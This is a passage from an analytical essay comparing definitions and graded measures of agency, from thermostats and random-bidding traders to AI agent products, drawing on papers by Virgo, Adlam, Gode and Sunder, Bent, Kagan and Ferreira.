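These four combinations lead only to one another, so the room stays within the limits. The observer can now use the table to work out the thermostat's beliefs. While the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and while it is off, at 20 or 21. Suppose the heater is on and the thermostat senses 21 degrees. A person in its place would conclude that the room had been at 20 and was now at 21. The heater switches off, and the thermostat's new belief is "20 or 21". This is vaguer than the person's conclusion, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget details as long as its belief still includes every possibility the evidence leaves open.

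The theorem also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its belief about the door never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues eliminate suspects. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and their proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

They acknowledge that the observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set of lasting states to use, and that different choices lead to different beliefs. If the observer chooses the set of all possible states, every system that senses and acts is a good regulator, including a stone and the vacuum cleaner that never sucks. The beliefs we attribute to such a system can then be that the environment might be in any state. The theorem can therefore apply to everything in the textbook definition,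 but only by allowing models that contain no information. Richens and colleagues exclude the thermostat, which lets them recover actual probabilities from the agents that remain.

### A result that needs deliberation

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) deliberately choose a narrow definition of an agent. Their agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. They say that some approaches in artificial intelligence count a thermostat as an agent, but that they want to study the kind of agency people show when deciding whether to walk or take the bus.

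They ask whether a purely quantum system, one without the interaction with its surroundings that makes large objects behave classically, could be an agent in this sense. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1 or in a superposition α·0 + β·1, where α and β determine the probabilities of finding 0 or 1. Quantum operations are linear, so applying one to α·0 + β·1 gives α times its result for 0 plus β times its result for 1.

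It follows that no operation can copy every unknown state. A copier that turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 must turn the superposition into

α·00 + β·11

but two real copies of it would be

α²·00 + αβ·01 + αβ·10 + β²·11

These are equal only if α or β is zero. Physicists call this the no-cloning theorem.

Adlam and colleagues argue that to deliberate, an agent must copy information from its surroundings to make a model, and then copy the model to try out each action. Taking a state out of the environment instead of copying it doesn't help, because the model then describes something that is no longer there. They also consider an environment that already contains as many identical copies of the state as the agent wants. The agent can then try out two actions, but it can't reliably carry out the better one. An operation that takes the first action when only the first trial succeeds, and the second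 when only the second succeeds, will generally produce a mixture of the two actions when the trials end in superpositions. They conclude that approximate copying isn't accurate or general enough to solve these problems.

The conclusion depends on the narrow definition. Adlam and colleagues accept that a purely quantum system can carry out a single calculation from input to output exactly, since this needs no copying. A quantum device that simply reacted to its surroundings would meet Russell and Norvig's definition, and the paper's title would then be false.

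The narrow definition supports a result that a wider one can't. But the physics behind that result concerns copying, and it applies to agents only on the premise that an agent has to copy its model. Adlam and colleagues support their definition by citing the two world-model theorems, which show only that an agent's choices contain information about its environment. The theorems do not establish whether the agent makes a model, copies it and compares the results. Adlam and colleagues separately argue that an agent couldn't use a stored table of correct actions instead, because the table would be impossibly large in any complex environment. This is a good reason to expect real agents to use models, but it depends on memory limits that neither theorem assumes.

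### Random traders in an efficient market

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) got a striking result from agents with hardly any competence. They replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* explains that in such an auction a buyer may bid and a seller may name an asking price at any time. A bid that meets the lowest asking price leads to a sale at that price, and an asking price at or below the highest bid leads to a sale at that bid.

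Gode and Sunder gave each buyer program a value for the goods and each seller program a cost. In one version, the programs could bid or ask without regard to these amounts. In the other, a budget constraint prevented buyers from paying more than their value and sellers from accepting less than their cost. The programs did not learn or try to make a profit in either version.

Economists measure a market's allocative efficiency by dividing the total gains from trade by the largest total possible. Gode and Sunder report an efficiency "close to 100 percent" when the budget constraint applies. LiCalzi and colleagues describe this efficiency as similar to what human subjects achieve in laboratory markets.

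A simplified market shows why the constraint helps so much. Suppose a seller whose cost is 2 asks for 5, and three buyers value the item at 10, 6 and 1. Each round, one of the three, picked at random, makes a bid, until someone bids at least 5. The total gain is largest, at 8, if the buyer who values the item at 10 gets it.

If each buyer bids at random between zero and their own value, the first buyer's bid is high enough half the time, the second's one time in six and the third's never, so the first buyer is three times as likely as the second to get the item. The average gain is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7, or 88% of the maximum. Without the constraint, if all three bid at random over the same range, each is equally likely to win, and the average gain is (8 + 4 − 1)/3, or about 46% of the maximum. The constraint gives buyers who value the item more a better chance of getting it, although none of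 them is trying to get a bargain.

Gode and Sunder conclude that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and doesn't depend on the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. An economist who saw only the efficient result might have inferred that the traders were rational, and so attributed to them a result that came mostly from the rules of their environment.

How rational the trading programs are depends partly on where we draw the agent boundary. Gode and Sunder treat the budget constraint as a discipline that the market imposes. LiCalzi and colleagues call the same traders "individually rational", meaning only that they never trade at a loss. The programs make the same bids whether the constraint is part of the trader or part of the auction.

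The result also doesn't extend to everything that senses and acts. A trader that never bid would stay within its budget, but a market of such traders would have zero efficiency. Random bidding works because it eventually produces bids high enough for a sale.

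## Degrees and dimensions of agency in place of a dividing line

Some researchers define agents broadly and then describe how those agents differ. They might place all systems on one scale from less to more agency, or grade each system separately on memory, learning and other dimensions without combining the grades into one score. With either method, they can also set a threshold and call only the systems above it agents.

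In 1996, Franklin and Graesser described agents using both a scale and a profile of properties. The scale runs from the thermostat up to people and some animals, which have several senses, many possible actions and conflicting drives. By their definition, every agent responds promptly to changes, controls its own actions, is goal-oriented and runs continuously. Optional properties such as learning and mobility define subclasses, but the profile doesn't rank a mobile agent that can't learn above or below a learning agent that can't move.

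The thermostat fits this list badly. Franklin and Graesser explain "goal-oriented" as not simply acting in response to the environment, but a thermostat only responds to the temperature. They also describe an earlier classification by Brustoloni, whose simplest class, the regulation agent, reacts to each input as it arrives and neither plans nor learns. That describes a thermostat well. If regulation agents are agents, then being goal-oriented in Franklin and Graesser's sense should be an optional property.

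### Levels of description

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that a system is an agent only at a stated level of abstraction, meaning a chosen set of features that an observer records. At that level, the system must interact with its environment, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes.

The controller that copes with a rewired heater stores the result of its hourly trials as a number b. An observer who records only temperatures and switching sees the controller change its rule after the rewiring, but an observer who also records b sees it follow a single fixed formula. The controller is therefore an agent at the first observer's level but not at the second's.

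Judging agency relative to a stated level of abstraction is better than Russell and Norvig's "can be viewed as", because people who accept the same level can check each other's verdicts, just as they can check whether a car is moving relative to the road. But someone still has to choose the level, and that choice can settle the question in advance. If the level includes a program's full code and everything in its memory, hardly any software counts as changing its rules.

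Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, seek a definition of agency that excludes some interacting systems but doesn't require consciousness. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in its next interaction with them. Such agents range from those with simple reflexes to those that plan. The simplest models only sort inputs into categories. More complex agents have models that affect one another, and still more complex ones draw on a stored history or simulate possible futures.

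A thermostat seems to qualify at the bottom of this range, since it sorts temperatures into those that call for heat and those that don't. To compare systems further up, Barzegar and colleagues suggest measuring a model's complexity by counting its elements, then the relations between pairs, then those between triples. Suppose a sorting machine recognizes ten kinds of fruit but represents no relations among them, while an animal knows three places and the distance between each pair. The machine has more elements but the animal has more relations, so we can't say which is the more complex agent without knowing how many elements one relation is worth.

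Barzegar and colleagues also set a threshold. Something without parts can't build a model, so an elementary particle isn't an agent, though a system of four electrons might be. Yet in a footnote they allow that a single electron could in principle qualify, if we treat its position and spin as two parts that together categorize its surroundings. They accept that the verdict depends on perspective, so an atom can qualify if we regard it as composed of particles, but not as a single thing.

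### Agents as software products

Writers on AI software often treat agency as a matter of degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines it as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to do so, and counts a system as an agent if that degree is "relatively high". A program that labels images has little agency. A language model alone isn't an agent either, but developers can make it more agentic by adding memory, tools and a procedure for planning. AutoGPT, for example, takes a broad goal and has the model repeatedly write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

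This definition condenses four measures from an earlier paper by Chan and others: how little people have specified the system's behaviour, how directly it affects the world, how goal-directed it is and how far ahead it can pursue goals. A system may score high on some and low on others. A program that trades shares without anyone approving each trade affects the world very directly, but it has little freedom if its programmer wrote out its rules in full, and a short horizon if it looks only seconds ahead. Chan and colleagues want to know where agents are in use because agents can do damage before a person notices, and they mention automated trading's part in the "flash crash" of 2010. For their purpose, directness might deserve more weight than planning, but someone studying how machines plan would weigh the two differently.

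The AI Agent Index, a public database of AI products, needs a dividing line to determine which products to list. Its 2024 edition based its criteria on the same four measures instead of choosing among existing definitions, and aimed to capture systems that could have significant impacts. The 2025 edition lists thirty products, each of which had to be autonomous, pursue complex goals, interact directly with its environment and be general enough to handle loosely specified instructions and new tasks. Each also had to be important in at least one way, such as public interest or market significance, and satisfy practical conditions such as public availability.

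These criteria exclude an oil-refinery controller and a chess program, since neither can take on a new kind of task. They also exclude any system that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. That is sensible for a database of products that people can obtain, but releasing a system wouldn't turn it into an agent, so leaving one out is a decision about what to document. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) also notes that it uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop.

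### Bent's five dimensions

Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that such varied uses of "agent" make research hard to compare and may mislead policymakers. At one prominent conference, a paper used "agents" for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while another used it for systems trained to play hide-and-seek. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become "a noise term".

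Companies also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools. A robot lawnmower could meet the first definition but not the second. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that product descriptions often leave unclear whether a system that simply answers prompts would count as an agent.

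Bent proposes a minimum that every agent must meet, followed by a profile over five dimensions, each graded as threshold, intermediate or advanced. The table shows these levels as 1, 2 and 3. It gives Bent's grades for a robot vacuum cleaner and for a personal assistant built on a language model, with an invented stock-control program beside them. The vacuum cleaner gets 0 for learning because Bent says it can't improve through experience.

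| Dimension | Vacuum cleaner | Personal assistant | Stock-control program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction with its environment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Goal-directed behaviour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Consistent memory over time | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Learning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The assistant's grade is at least as high as the vacuum cleaner's in every dimension, so we can rank those two without deciding how much each dimension matters. The ranking of the vacuum cleaner and the stock program depends on that decision. Their grades both add up to 6, but the stock program leads 8 to 6 if learning counts double, and the vacuum cleaner leads 8 to 6 if autonomy counts double.

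Most pairs could be like this. If systems were equally likely to have any of the four grades in each dimension, and the dimensions were unrelated, one system would be at least as high as another in a given dimension with probability 10/16. The chance that one of the two is at least as high in all five is then

2 × (10/16)⁵ − (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.19

where the last term avoids counting identical profiles twice. Four pairs in five would have no ranking until somebody chose weights.

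The choice of weights matters much less if the dimensions rise and fall together. Psychologists have a similar argument for a single scale of mental ability, because people who do well on one sort of test tend to do well on others. Bent says that the dimensions of agency influence one another. For example, better memory allows a system to model its environment in more detail, and a system that learns can form more complex goals. These connections are plausible, but Bent gives no measurements of their strength, and the vacuum cleaner combines fair autonomy with no learning. Testing many systems in all five dimensions would show whether it is an exception, though the result might depend on the sample. Products built on similar language models could easily improve in every dimension at once, even if robots and bacteria show no such pattern.

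### Looking for a common unit

Lassiter and Bent have collected the tests that researchers use for each dimension. Even within environmental interaction, the tests use different units. One score for navigation is

(1/N) × Σ S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where N is the number of trials, S is 1 if the system reaches its destination and 0 if it fails, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route it took. A robot that takes 12.5 metres to get somewhere 10 metres away scores 0.8 for that trial. If it fails the next trial, its average is 0.4.

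Another score, for using software tools, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool and subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. It divides the total by the number of opportunities. A program that has ten opportunities, makes the best use of a tool in seven, misuses a tool in one and ignores a better tool in two scores (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5. We have no reason to think that 0.5 for tools means more interaction with the environment than 0.4 for navigation.

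Such tests also measure how well a system does a task, not how much of an agent it is. A tram on a straight track would get a perfect navigation score because it always takes the shortest route to the next stop. The difference doesn't matter to a buyer who wants to know whether a delivery robot gets lost, and the buyer doesn't need a total score either. But once we have the separate scores, it is no longer clear what calling the robot an agent adds.

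### Where to put the minimum

Bent's minimum requires an agent to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue adaptable goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings that persists between interactions. These requirements give the word content by excluding simple chatbots, programs that only classify things, and static expert systems, which apply a fixed store of specialist rules.

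The thermostat fails too, because it reacts without planning. The chess program plans, but its goal is always to win, and Bent says that goals should adapt rather than stay fixed. Applied strictly, this standard would also exclude the vacuum cleaner, whose one objective is to clean. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they can't learn, but learning isn't among the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't learn either.

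Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look inside the system, because they think that outward behaviour can be misleading. They divide systems into three classes:

- Class I: output = gain × input
- Class II: output = T(input), where the operation T is fixed but may draw on past inputs
- Class III: output = T(input), and each output can change T for the next input

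An amplifier that doubles every signal is in Class I. A circuit that smooths a signal by averaging it over time is in Class II. An example of Class III is a volume control that starts by doubling its input and halves its gain whenever the output exceeds 10. A first input of 8 produces 16, which halves the gain, so a second input of 8 produces 8.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. They simulated three devices and fed each a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, measuring in four-second windows how strongly the output followed the input. The thermostat's response stayed equally strong throughout. The response of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has received before, settled to a constant strength. The third device was a memristor with added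 variables that slowly adjusted its sensitivity, and its response grew stronger as the frequency rose. This third device is in Class III, although Kagan and colleagues say it doesn't learn.

The simulations show that the three devices behave differently, but the classes are less clear. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, though engineers generally use both names for a controller that switches fully on or fully off. They say one can work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from noise. Yet knowing that a heater is on doesn't tell us whether the room is at 15 degrees or 18. Their simulated thermostat also turns on and off on a fixed schedule whatever its input, which would make it useless for controlling a room's temperature.

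The examples of Class II include the RC low-pass filter, a simple smoothing circuit. Its voltage follows the same equation as the temperature of a stone that closes half the gap with the air temperature every hour, so the stone belongs in a higher class than an on/off thermostat. Neither qualifies as an agent, but this ranking is odd for a hierarchy that is supposed to lead towards agency.

The line between Classes II and III depends on what we count as memory. The volume control, like the heating controller, follows one fixed rule if we treat its gain as a stored number. Kagan and colleagues reason this way about the ordinary memristor. They call its operation fixed because its internal state changes under a law that stays the same. But the laws governing the adaptive memristor's extra variables stay the same too. Abel and colleagues hold that agency depends on a frame of reference. Kagan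 and colleagues object that agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system, but their own highest class seems to have the same problem, because what belongs in it depends on what we count as memory.

Their condition also conflicts with Bent's. A vacuum cleaner that stores maps but never changes how it uses them would most naturally be in Class II, so by their condition it couldn't be an agent, but Bent counts it as one.

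Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a minimum with five parts. An agent must have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose its behaviour within constraints and revise itself in response to feedback. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its main concern is how a personal assistant should decide whether to do anything at all. In Ferreira's model, a commitment becomes eligible for action when its readiness λ exceeds a bar ϑ:

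λ > ϑ

The bar depends on the context. Suppose a message gives the assistant's commitment to keep its user informed a readiness of 0.5. If the bar is 0.7 during a meeting, the assistant stays quiet. If an emergency lowers the bar to 0.3, the assistant has to decide how to respond, and may still decide to wait.

The thermostat does not qualify as an agent because its threshold is fixed, it doesn't judge what matters, and its response is wired in. Ferreira says its temperature setting does record what the owner wants it to do, so he calls it a delegated system but not a delegated agent. This separates whether a machine is an agent from whether it works on someone's behalf, two questions that people often treat as one.

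But many thermostats have thresholds that change. One might let the room get colder when nobody is home or when electricity is expensive, and keep it warmer when a baby is asleep. Ferreira would say that these are still rules for predefined categories, while a judgment of what matters takes in the whole context. However, an engineer could keep adding conditions, and Ferreira requires each of the five parts to be present only "at least in part". Someone then has to decide how much judgment is enough, which the minimum was supposed to settle.

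### Temperature and species

A defender of degrees can reply that sciences often use concepts before anyone has settled their boundaries. Biologists still disagree about how to define a species. Polar bears and grizzly bears can interbreed and have fertile young, so some definitions would make it hard to classify them as separate species. Yet a zoologist who finds that several polar bears live mainly on seals has good reason to expect the same of the next one.

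This is a good reply to anyone who rejects "agent" because of its borderline cases. But we also learn very little from the clear cases of the wide definition. If we find that several vacuum cleaners return to their chargers, we have no reason to expect anything similar of a chess program, even though all of them are clearly agents under that definition.

Temperature is a better model for a scale. Instrument makers made graduated thermometers in the early eighteenth century, more than a hundred years before physicists defined temperature without relying on a particular substance. Alcohol and mercury thermometers marked to match at two fixed points gave slightly different readings in between. But both kinds ranked any two baths in the same order, and the bath that ranked hotter would warm the other on contact.

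Existing tests related to agency sometimes put the same systems in different orders. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness ranks a thermostat that always makes the right choice above a mouse that sometimes misses the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' test favours the mouse, because only the mouse adapts when its actions have different effects. A profile can record both results. To say which of the two is more of an agent, we would need a reason to prefer one test to the other.
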